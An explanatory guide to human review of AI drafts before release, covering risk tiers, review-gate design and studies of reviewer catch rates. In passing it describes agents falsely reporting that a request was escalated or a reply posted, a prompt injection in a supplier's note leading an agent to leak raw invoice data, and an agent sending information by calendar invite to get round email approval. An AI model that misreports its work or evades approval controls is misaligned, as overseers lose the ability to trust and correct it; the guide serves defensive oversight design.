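# Human review of AI drafts before release: review gates, vendor checks and oversight records for moderate-risk uses

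## What is a moderate-risk use of AI, and why does a person review it?

Organisations commonly sort their uses of artificial intelligence (AI) into tiers by risk and apply stricter controls to the riskier tiers. A moderate-risk use is one in which AI output could harm people outside the organisation, but a person reviews each output before it can do so. Typically, a language model drafts a reply to a customer, an advertisement or a software change, and an employee reads the draft and decides whether to release it.

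A draft affects nobody else while it sits on the employee's screen. It has an external consequence, meaning an effect on people outside the drafting process, once someone releases it by sending the message, publishing the page or deploying the code. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make a similar distinction for AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out their own steps. The paper separates recommendation, decision and execution, and distinguishes a model's output from an agent's action. A sentence that is harmless as output can cost a company money once it is sent. For example, if a model writes "we will refund the full £400", the company tells the customer to expect £400 only when it sends the message.

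Review before release gives someone a chance to find a mistake while it is still easy to fix, and it makes a person responsible for the text. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), the reviewer is expected to confirm that the output is correct and fit for use, and to be willing to stand behind it. How often reviewers actually find the mistakes is a separate question that has to be measured.

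### Where published schemes put a reviewed draft

Published schemes differ in how many tiers they use and what they put in the middle. Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* uses low, moderate and high tiers for AI systems that touch the university's administrative data or its most sensitive records. The low tier covers internal search and summarising. The moderate tier covers systems that analyse internal business data, inform internal decisions or use tools within a defined workflow, and Stanford's examples include AI-generated text and customer service chatbots. The high tier covers admissions screening, human resources functions and actions that are hard to reverse.

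A reviewed draft would usually fall in the moderate tier of Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)*. The controls for that tier are accuracy testing, monitoring and a way to pass problems to a person. Approval by a person is instead on a separate list of good practices, which covers external communications, publishing, spending and deployments in any tier. The framework also categorizes each system by whether its audience is one individual, an internal workflow or people outside. Stanford describes the framework as neither a policy nor a mandate.

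The State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) has no middle risk tier. It classifies a use as lower-risk only if the use avoids the more sensitive classes of data, has an internal audience and gets appropriate human review. A public audience alone makes a use higher-risk, and the state's chief information officer must then approve it. Customer service is among the higher-risk examples, so an agency cannot reclassify it as lower-risk by having an employee check each reply. The state does not allow decisions without appropriate human review at any risk level.

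The State of Oregon's *Copilot General Usage Procedure* (2026), which covers Microsoft's office assistant, also has something like a middle tier. It gives each combination of task and audience one of four ratings. Text that the assistant generates from an employee's detailed notes is "routine use" for limited or personal purposes, needs documented human review for circulation within an agency, and is rated "use caution" for the public. If the employee gives only a vague prompt and the assistant supplies more than about three quarters of the text, the state discourages public use altogether. Stanford's tiers also depend on a system's exposure to outsiders, but unlike Oregon's ratings, they don't depend on the machine's share of the writing.

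The University of California's *AI Risk Assessment Process* lists thirteen risks, with factors that aggravate or mitigate each. It has no fixed tiers and lets each campus choose a rating method, such as a score from 1 to 5. Where a system supports highly consequential decisions such as hiring, human validation of its results counts as a mitigating factor. The university also warns against relying on a total score, because low scores on some risks can hide a serious one.

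Australian agencies rate the risk of an AI use twice. The Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment* defines inherent risk as the level before any new controls and residual risk as the level after them. The highest rating in any category becomes the overall inherent rating, and assessors who disagree use the higher rating. Adding a review step can lower the residual rating but does not change the inherent one. Under the Australian Government's *Internal review and next steps*, from a pilot version of the scheme, a medium or high rating triggers a legal review, after which an internal governance body may accept the medium risks.

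These schemes differ mainly in whether human review counts towards the risk rating, more than in their number of tiers. Oregon makes review a condition of the lower tier, and California lowers the rating for it. In both states, the rating is only as sound as the review. If busy employees start approving drafts without reading them, the rating will understate the risk. The Australian method is more cumbersome, but it keeps the underlying hazard visible, which seems better for a tier that depends so heavily on one person's attention.

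### Three tests for the moderate tier

Three questions are enough to place most uses:

- Could the output harm someone outside the organisation?
- Can a person stop it before it does?
- Is the likely harm limited and repairable?

A use of AI is moderate-risk if its output could plausibly harm someone outside the organization, a person can step in before the output takes effect, and the possible harm is neither grave nor permanent. If the output could not plausibly harm an outsider, the use belongs in a lower tier. If nobody can step in before the output takes effect, the use belongs in a higher tier, because its safety has to come from something other than approval. A use that could cause grave or permanent harm also belongs in a higher tier, even if an employee approves every output, because careful reviewers still miss errors and harm of that kind cannot be put right.

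The test says "likely" because it concerns the ordinary mistakes a model makes in a task. Almost any email could lead to disaster in some scenario, so a tier based on worst cases would include almost everything. A refund email that promises £400 when the customer was due £40 causes annoyance and perhaps a loss, but a second email can largely correct it. A message that gives a patient the wrong dose may cause harm that can't be undone.

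Each use of an AI tool gets its own risk tier, because the same model can summarise minutes and rank job applicants, and those uses need different treatment. Stanford asks for a new classification when a system gains new data, new tools, a new audience or a materially different model. The tests cover only the tool's output. Confidential information that an employee pastes into the tool is a separate hazard, and both Stanford and Oregon raise the rating for sensitive data.

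A draft can cause harm by including something wrong, such as a false price (an error of commission), or by leaving out something necessary, such as a warning (an error of omission). For example, a refund email might state the right amount and order number but not mention that the customer must return the goods within 30 days. The customer may then lose the refund even though every sentence in the email is true.

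Errors of commission and errors of omission need different checks. A reviewer can find a false price by comparing the draft with the price list, but can find a missing deadline only by already knowing that the draft should include one. Oregon's example of review for low-risk internal work focuses on names, dates, amounts, policy references and conclusions. These all appear in the draft, so a reviewer who followed only that list would look almost entirely for errors of commission. The state's wider framework does call for agencies to check outputs for completeness, but it doesn't list what a complete output contains.

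### Approving, monitoring and auditing

People use "human oversight" for at least three arrangements. A person may approve each output before it is released. A person may monitor a system that acts by itself and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Or a person may review only aggregate results, such as complaint counts, error rates or a weekly sample.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 customer replies a day and misstates the returns period in one of every hundred. If an employee must approve each reply, they see all ten of the day's faulty replies before customers do. Someone who monitors live traffic may notice the error and stop the system, but only after the first few customers have read it. By the time an auditor does a weekly check, about 70 wrong replies have gone out. If the auditor reads a random sample of 100 replies, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none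 of them is wrong.

Aggregate review can reveal a pattern that no single draft shows, but it cannot protect the individual customer, and the moderate tier depends on that protection. Only approval of each output meets the definition. A review gate enforces this through a technical control that blocks release until an authorised person approves the output.

The phrase "human in the loop" can mean different arrangements. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) defines it as active human participation in the operation, supervision and decision-making of an automated system, which covers both an approver and a supervisor. The state's documentation guide is narrower and includes approval of release, but it also allows checking only a sample of repetitive work, such as turning scanned pages into text.

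A message sent by a person has not necessarily been reviewed by one. In May 2026, an OregonLive story carried by Community Plus (2026) reported that an employee of Oregon's labour bureau had answered a question about the state's paid leave laws with text copied from an unauthorised AI tool.

### Why "high-risk" in law means something else

Managers choose an organization's internal risk tiers, while the law defines legal risk categories, and the two can share a name. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk under European Union law: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The Commission puts most AI systems in the bottom two. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo outside assessment, or if its intended purpose appears in a list called Annex III.

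That list spans eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Within each area, it covers only the uses it names, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It does not include ordinary customer replies, shoe advertisements or routine software changes. Most drafting therefore falls outside the high-risk category, but a tool that recommends whether to grant someone a public benefit falls inside it, even if its output looks like a draft letter.

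Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk category. The Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot alter. The law requires human oversight for systems that are already high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, improves finished human work, or detects patterns in past decisions. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

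The exemption for improving human work covers AI that polishes a text a person has already finished. It does not apply when AI produces the assessment and a person checks it afterwards, as happens at a review gate.

The Annex III rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Parliament's research service updated this timeline in October 2026 after legislators amended the law. An organisation in the EU is better off checking the legal list before it applies its own tests, because a low internal risk rating is no defence for a listed use.

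### Five uses classified

| Use | Could it harm someone outside? | Can a person stop it first? | Is the likely harm limited and repairable? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summary | Not directly | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Drafted refund email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| Chatbot that replies unaided | Yes | No | Often | High |
| AI-written advertisement | Yes | Yes | Usually | Moderate |
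| Ranking of job applicants | Yes | Only in part | No | High |

An internal meeting summary is low-risk because it stays among colleagues, who can correct it. It is no longer low-risk if someone forwards it to a client or uses it to settle a customer's complaint, because its audience or purpose has changed.

The refund email is the clearest example of a moderate-risk use. It can mislead a customer about money, but an employee can stop it before it goes out, and a correction repairs most of the damage. Oregon would still classify the use as higher-risk because its audience is the public.

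A chatbot that answers customers unaided may write the same words as the refund email, but it belongs in a higher tier only because nobody reads its answers before the customer does. Stanford rates customer service chatbots as moderate, which shows that organisations apply these labels differently, and a bot that only gives opening hours could reasonably be placed in a lower tier. Under European law, chatbots mostly face a different kind of requirement, which is to help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system. These duties start on 2 August 2026, according to Piñeiro (2026) in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*.

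An advertisement is a moderate-risk use if a person approves it before publication, though it is closer to high-risk than the email is. A false price reaches many people at once, and a correction will not reach all of them. The subject of an advertisement can also make the use high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that writes a job description from requirements a recruiter has already set is exempt from the high-risk category. A tool that makes up the required qualifications itself is high-risk, and a tool that targets job advertisements at selected people is also high-risk in most cases.

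Ranking job applicants belongs in the high tier even though a recruiter makes the final choice. The Commission's draft considers nearly the same arrangement, in which recruiters can review and override the scores, and still classes the system as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. Stanford, Oregon and the University of California all single out hiring or worker evaluation for similar concern. A recruiter who reads the top five files can reject a poor candidate among them, but will probably never open the file of a good candidate whom the system ranked fortieth. That applicant loses the job without learning why, and a later message can't correct the harm.

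## How does a review gate work, from draft to release?

A review gate works in seven steps. Someone makes a request, the AI writes a draft with its sources attached, software runs automated checks, the system routes the draft to a reviewer, the reviewer decides what to do with it, the system releases the approved version, and staff correct any errors found later. The reviewer's decision protects the customer only if the reviewer has the right material and the draft can't be released without their approval.

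*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes an open format for recording work that people and AI agents share. In one of its main examples, a refund, an agent looks up the order, drafts a reply and proposes a credit. The credit is above a set limit, so a reviewer must check it. The reviewer changes the wording and raises the credit above a second limit, so other staff must authorise it before a separate agent issues the money. The format is still a draft specification and its cases are illustrations, so they show how a gate can be arranged but not how well gates perform.

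A simpler case illustrates every step. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer's coat arrives on 2 March and doesn't fit, and on 20 March she emails to ask whether she can still get her £85 back.

### From the request to the decision

The system keeps the customer's email word for word and links it to her order. A paraphrase such as "customer asks about refund" would lose the delivery date, which decides the case.

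The model looks up the order and the returns policy and drafts a reply: "Our refund period is 14 days, so we are unable to refund your order." The shop's refund period was 14 days until last year, and the model took the number from an old help page. The system attaches the order record and the current policy to the draft.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a support agent refuses a refund because the order is outside a 14-day window. The record of the refusal includes the name of the refund policy file, which a reviewer can use to open the policy but not to tell whether anyone has edited it since. Another record in the paper also includes a document's hash, a short code calculated from the document's contents that changes whenever they do.

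Next, software runs simple checks to confirm that the order exists, that the recipient placed it, and that any amount in the draft matches the order. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of tests for office agents, includes a task with two customer accounts that look alike, and a recipient check is well suited to catching that kind of mix-up. The coat email passes every check because none of them compares the draft with the policy.

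A checker also needs a result for cases it can't settle. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a checker for agents' actions that returns "allowed", "violation" or, where the records are incomplete, "unknown". Their gate blocks both violations and unknown cases, which is the safer default. A draft that gets an "allowed" result still needs a person's approval.

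The system then routes the draft to someone with the right knowledge and authority. For the coat email, that means an employee who knows the returns policy and is authorised to grant or refuse an £85 refund. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers a useful test of competence, which is whether the reviewer could do the task unaided. Someone who couldn't have answered the customer from the policy shouldn't approve the answer. This matters even among professionals. In one of Shahid and colleagues' invented cases, a junior lawyer approves a contract clause that looks standard, and a partner notices only later that this client is entitled to different terms.

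The reviewer can approve the draft, edit it, reject it or escalate it. In the coat case, she opens the policy, finds the 30-day period and counts 18 days from delivery to the customer's email, so the customer has until 1 April. She could reject the draft and ask for another, but editing is quicker: "You can return the coat until 1 April, and we will refund £85 when it reaches us."

That edit changes the decision from a refusal to an acceptance, rather than just softening the tone. Shahid and colleagues include an optional field to record whether an edit changed the decision or only the wording, because an AI that often makes the right decision but words it clumsily needs a different fix from one that makes the wrong decision.

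If the customer had written that a shop assistant promised her 60 days, the reviewer might have lacked the authority to honour the promise and would have escalated the case. Teams have to set up an escalation path before anyone needs it. Under *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, the path specifies what triggers an escalation, who receives it and how soon they must respond. Stanford University also advises teams to define an owner, a reviewer and an escalation path for each agent.

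### What the reviewer has to see

The reviewer caught the wrong refund period because the policy was next to the draft. The draft was fluent and dealt with the right order, so without the policy she would have had to rely on memory.

A reviewer needs the original request, the evidence, the rule that applies and the exact message that will go out. The AI's account of its work is a poor substitute for any of these. In the coat case, the model might have summarised its work as "customer is outside the refund period, polite refusal drafted", which would match the draft because both contain the same mistake.

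Several refund tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* test for other kinds of false account. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the limit, and the agent may falsely reply that it has passed the request to Finance. In another, a gateway blocks the agent's reply, and the agent may falsely report that the reply was posted. In a third, the customer claims in a planted comment that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. A reviewer who read only the agent's report would be unlikely to spot any of this, but the system's records would show no request to Finance, no posted reply and no approval.

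The problem gets worse when an agent has taken many steps before it asks for approval. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can find the problem only by learning what went into the file.

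Their design therefore shows the user's original restriction verbatim and takes the history from a recorder that never relies on the agent's description. It also gives the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, with links to the evidence. In their experiment, people approved 55.0% of unsafe actions when they saw a short prompt and 24.2% when they saw the organised evidence. Most of the improvement came from having the information at all.

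A refund email needs far less than this. One screen can hold the customer's message, the draft, the order record and the relevant policy clause. The software should fetch the clause from the shop's current policy, because a model that drafted from an old help page could paste in the old clause as its evidence. To help reviewers catch omissions, the screen should also list what every refund reply must contain, such as the return deadline and who pays the postage.

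### What makes the gate binding

So far the shop has a good review process, but nothing yet forces the draft to go through it. Three technical rules do that.

The AI must not have permission to release drafts. In Microsoft's email system, the Mail.ReadWrite permission lets an application create and edit messages but not send them. Sending requires a separate permission, Mail.Send. The shop can give the drafting tool Mail.ReadWrite and reserve Mail.Send for a release service that sends only approved drafts. Google lists no Gmail permission that allows managing drafts without sending; its "compose" permission covers both. A shop that uses Gmail would have to put its own software between the AI and Gmail. That software would hold the Google credential, and the AI could only request that it save a draft.

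An agent can also send information outside the company without using email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that requires approval before an agent emails an outsider. The agent schedules a meeting with the outsider instead, and the calendar invitation contains the information. The paper's remedy is to require approval for any action that sends information outside, whichever tool the agent uses. Stanford suggests acceptance tests such as "no external emails without approval", and a careful tester would also try calendar invitations, shared documents and customer-visible ticket comments.

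Approval must apply to one exact version. When the reviewer approves the coat email, the system calculates a hash of the text, the recipient and any attachments. The release service calculates it again just before sending, and if the two hashes differ, the email goes back to review. Even changing "1 April" to "11 April" would change the hash.

Software teams have worked this way for years. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that without re-approval, a developer can get one version of the code approved and then submit another. It recommends a setting that cancels an approval when new changes arrive. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) adds that GitHub can also mark the approval of a pull request (a proposed code change) as out of date when the common starting point for comparing it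 with the main code shifts. Similarly, if the returns policy changes between approval and sending, the coat email might no longer be true even though its text is the same, so a new policy version should also reopen review.

The reviewer who corrected the coat email has become one of its writers, and some software teams would not let her approve it alone. The rule in Mergify's *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026) requires someone other than the author to approve the latest change before it can join the main code. One person working from the policy is probably enough for an £85 refund within the reviewer's limit. A second reader makes more sense where an edit raises the payment above that limit, as in Shahid and colleagues' refund case.

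A review gate must never treat silence as approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a notification for medium-risk actions, with perhaps 30 seconds in which the user can cancel before the action becomes final. It reserves blocking approval for high-risk, irreversible or costly actions. The notification isn't a review gate, because the action goes ahead if nobody cancels it in time. A gate holds the draft until a reviewer approves it. When the deadline approaches, the system can alert another reviewer, but it can't send the draft.

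Shahid and colleagues likewise insist that the record distinguish a deliberate "I should not decide this" from a timeout. They do allow defaults during drafting, when an agent can ask an employee a quick question, such as whether to refund or replace an item, and use a preset answer if the employee doesn't reply. This is harmless as long as the result is still a draft that a person will review.

### Correction after release

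The shop can't unsend an email, so it corrects an error in a sent email with a second message, which needs its own approval. It also has to look for the same error elsewhere. In another of Shahid and colleagues' cases, a customer disputes a card payment and cites a refund policy that the support bot got wrong. The company's founder replays the records and finds seven other tickets in which the same version of the bot quoted the same wrong policy.

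The shop should do a similar search after the coat email, even though the reviewer caught the mistake. If the model took "14 days" from an old help page, it may have done so before. The shop should search its recent replies for that figure, write to anyone it wrongly refused, and remove the page from the material the model can read. Otherwise the reviewer will have to keep correcting the same error and will eventually miss it.

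### Four gates that exist only on paper

An organisation can have an approval button and a named approver for every message and still have no effective review gate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight", where a person is nominally in charge but cannot in practice judge independently. The paper recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need.

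Bulk approval is the most familiar way for a review gate to fail. A reviewer selects 50 drafts and approves them with one click, and the coat email goes out with the 14-day period intact. Lack of time is often a better explanation for this than laziness. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes that review is substantive only if reviewers have at least as much time as the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs. If a shop produces 600 drafts a day and each needs three minutes, it needs 30 hours of reviewing a day. Four reviewers with five free hours each can supply 20, so they must either leave a third of the drafts unread or give each one two minutes.

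Naito offers this as an uncalibrated hypothesis about fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit work, but the same arithmetic applies to a help desk. Removing the "approve all" button helps only if the shop also hires reviewers or slows drafting. The shop can also keep trivial items out of the queue. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that too many approval prompts lead people to click "approve" reflexively, and suggests letting low-risk actions through automatically.

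Even an innocent edit after approval means the customer receives text that nobody approved. A colleague may tidy the wording, a translation tool may produce a French version, or a template may fill in the customer's name and deadline. The reviewer should therefore see the final message with every field filled in. Testers can check the gate by approving a draft, changing one word and trying to send it, which the gate should prevent.

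A reviewer's lack of authority to refuse a draft is harder to detect, since the software may work perfectly. The screen may have a "reject" button that nobody dares to use, because managers count drafts cleared per hour or routinely overrule refusals. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that, for high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard or override the output, and that organisations give the task to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. Most drafted emails fall outside those rules, but the standard is worth borrowing. In an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that the law requires a person who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. She offers no measurements, but the incentive she describes is easy to recognise.

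Managers can protect a refusal by giving reviewers time to make it and by limiting who may reverse it. If any colleague in a hurry can clear the coat reviewer's rejection, it is only advice. Software teams can now enforce this limit in GitHub. *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators choose which people, teams and applications may dismiss a review before a change is merged.

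The worst case is an agent that has the credentials to send drafts itself. This happens easily when an assistant works through an employee's own account, with all of the employee's permissions. The only gate may then be an instruction telling the agent to ask first. The agent may follow that instruction for months, then skip it because it misreads a request or because a customer's email contains hidden instructions. Stanford advises giving agents identities separate from personal accounts, with the least access they need. An administrator can find this fault by checking the agent's permissions, and fix it by removing the one that lets the agent send.

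## How often do reviewers catch errors in AI drafts?

A binding gate ensures that someone approves every draft, but the approver may still miss its errors. The catch rate is the share of drafts with an error in which the reviewer finds it. An escaped error is one that gets past the reviewer and goes out with the draft.

Catch rates are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Researchers therefore plant known errors in the material and count how many of them reviewers notice. In most published studies, reviewers found between a third and three fifths of the errors. In one large experiment, they found about one in seven.

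### Doctors reviewing drafted messages

The study closest to a customer-service review gate is a 2025 medical simulation by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each physician could edit 18 drafts before "sending" them, and four of the drafts contained a significant error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

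The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the defective drafts. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 15 of the 20 said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit therefore shows that the reviewer read some of the draft, but not that they checked its facts.

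The study was small, with only 20 physicians and four errors, and the physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies. All worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show how many would have made the same mistakes unaided. But the conditions were in some ways easier than real work, because the physicians had only 18 messages to answer and more than a fifth of the drafts were defective, far more than most organisations would tolerate from a tool.

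Suppose the same catch rate applied to the 1,000 customer replies a day described earlier, ten of which misstate the returns period. The reviewer would read all ten, correct three or four and release the other six or seven with the error. A returns period is easier to check than a diagnosis, so a help desk may do better, but it would have to measure its own catch rate to know.

### One dangerous command among many

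The largest experiment concerns software. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running code, has a manual mode that asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced those prompts with an automated checker as the default on most of its subscription plans. An automated checker is software, in this case another AI model, that tests an action before or instead of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which compared the checker with user approval.

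Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Approving the prompt did no damage because only its text had changed.

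The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated checker blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Adding human review to the checker would have stopped only six more, bringing the total to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit probably explains the drop. However, Anthropic does not say that it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts.

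With so many testers, the 13.6% figure is precise to within about two percentage points, but the test conditions were unusual. The project was artificial, the testers had none of their own files to lose, and each saw only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic was also testing its own product to support a decision to make it the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the checker would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a checker could score well on dangerous commands by blocking too much.

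The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds the main result believable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he accepts that the checker is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous actions. Whether a checker should replace reviewers depends on more than this comparison.

A permission prompt also differs from a drafted email because it is typically a line or two of code that interrupts other work, whereas reading drafts is the main task of a reviewer at a review gate. The 13.6% figure is therefore a better guide to how people handle approvals that interrupt them than to what a help desk should expect.

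### Other published catch rates

People do better when faults are common and they know roughly what to look for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action separately let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions and stopped about 60%. They had also just practised on two examples of each type of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

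Experts reviewing AI judgements catch errors at a somewhat lower rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they often left their own ratings unchanged, which matters at a review gate because customers are protected only if reviewers act on their doubts.

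*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) includes figures for twelve radiologists who looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the text alone. They found 61.8% on average, but individual results ranged from 42% to 92%. A team's average can therefore hide a reviewer who misses more than half of the errors.

Fox and colleagues also cite a review task from *CARE* (2026), in which three clinicians read source documents beside AI summaries and highlighted important sentences missing from the summaries. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues regard this as an optimistic upper bound. The clinicians had explicit instructions to look for omissions, which few reviewers of ordinary drafts get.

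| Study | Reviewers | What they had to find | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | Errors in drafted patient messages | About 33% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous coding command | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people without software backgrounds | Actions beyond the user's request | About 60% |
| *EduPanel* | Teaching experts | Wrong AI ratings of videos | 44% |
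| *CARE*, cited by Fox and colleagues | Clinicians | Omissions from medical summaries | 50.4% |
| Radiologists, cited by Fox and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Missing words | 61.8% |

The tasks differ too much for an average to be useful. Still, none of these groups came close to catching every error, and the group with the highest rate had one of the easier tasks. An organisation that has not measured its own reviewers would be rash to assume they catch more than about half the errors in its drafts.

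### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

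The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experienced radiologists were therefore much better at handling wrong suggestions, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

When people score poorly on cases where the AI's suggestion is wrong, it could also mean that those cases were hard. To show that the advice does harm, an experiment needs a comparison group that solves the same problems without it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

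People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted the faulty chatbot, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77.0% against 65.3%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

These participants were solving puzzles and had no duty to check a draft. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the phenomenon, not a complete account of how people use AI. They still raise the worry that a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a draft is right.

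*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of research showing that people who monitor for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as the watch gets longer. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. The catch rates above fit this pattern, since people stopped about 60% of faults when faults made up 7 in 18 actions and 13.6% when a fault appeared once in a session. But the people and tasks differed too much to attribute the gap to rarity.

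A reviewer who reads 60 drafts a day, 1% of them defective, will see about three defective drafts in a five-day week. If she catches one and no customer complains about the others, it will seem to her that the AI makes one mistake a week and that she finds it, so her daily work gives her no reason to look harder.

A better AI may lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an upgrade cuts the errors in 1,000 drafts from ten to two, and reviewers, now used to good drafts, catch 20% of errors instead of 50%. The errors that reach customers fall from 5 to 1.6, about a threefold reduction, even though errors in the drafts fell fivefold. These numbers are invented, but the lower catch rate follows from research on rare signals.

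Fatigue is the most familiar explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful with practice. They approved familiar prompts out of habit, and some skipped the review when a deadline was close. Some people stop reviewing altogether, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, since approving each action could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an alert user had little to judge.

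Fatigue and hurry don't fully explain why reviewers miss errors. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy, but those who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Reducing the number of decisions doesn't by itself make people careful with the remaining ones either. When Yan had participants set rules in advance, the number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but these participants stopped fewer of the overreaching actions than people who were asked about every action, mostly because they approved the actions when asked.

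### What a high approval rate can and can't show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic says this high rate suggests that many users click without reading, but concedes that most of the commands are probably safe. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts.

The share of drafts that reviewers reject depends on three things: the share of drafts that are defective (*q*), the catch rate (*c*), and the share of sound drafts that reviewers reject anyway (*f*). The relation is:

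rejection rate = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

A manager can't tell from the rejection rate alone how many drafts were defective, what share of those the reviewers caught, or how many sound drafts they rejected. Imagine three shops that each review 1,000 drafts and reject 30, a rejection rate of 3%. In the first, 30 drafts are defective and the reviewers catch them all. In the second, 90 are defective, and the reviewers catch 30 and approve the other 60. In the third, 30 are defective, but the reviewers approve them all and reject 30 sound drafts because they dislike the tone.

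Comparisons between approval rates are only slightly more helpful. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and infers that they scrutinize plans more closely. That may be right, but users may also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

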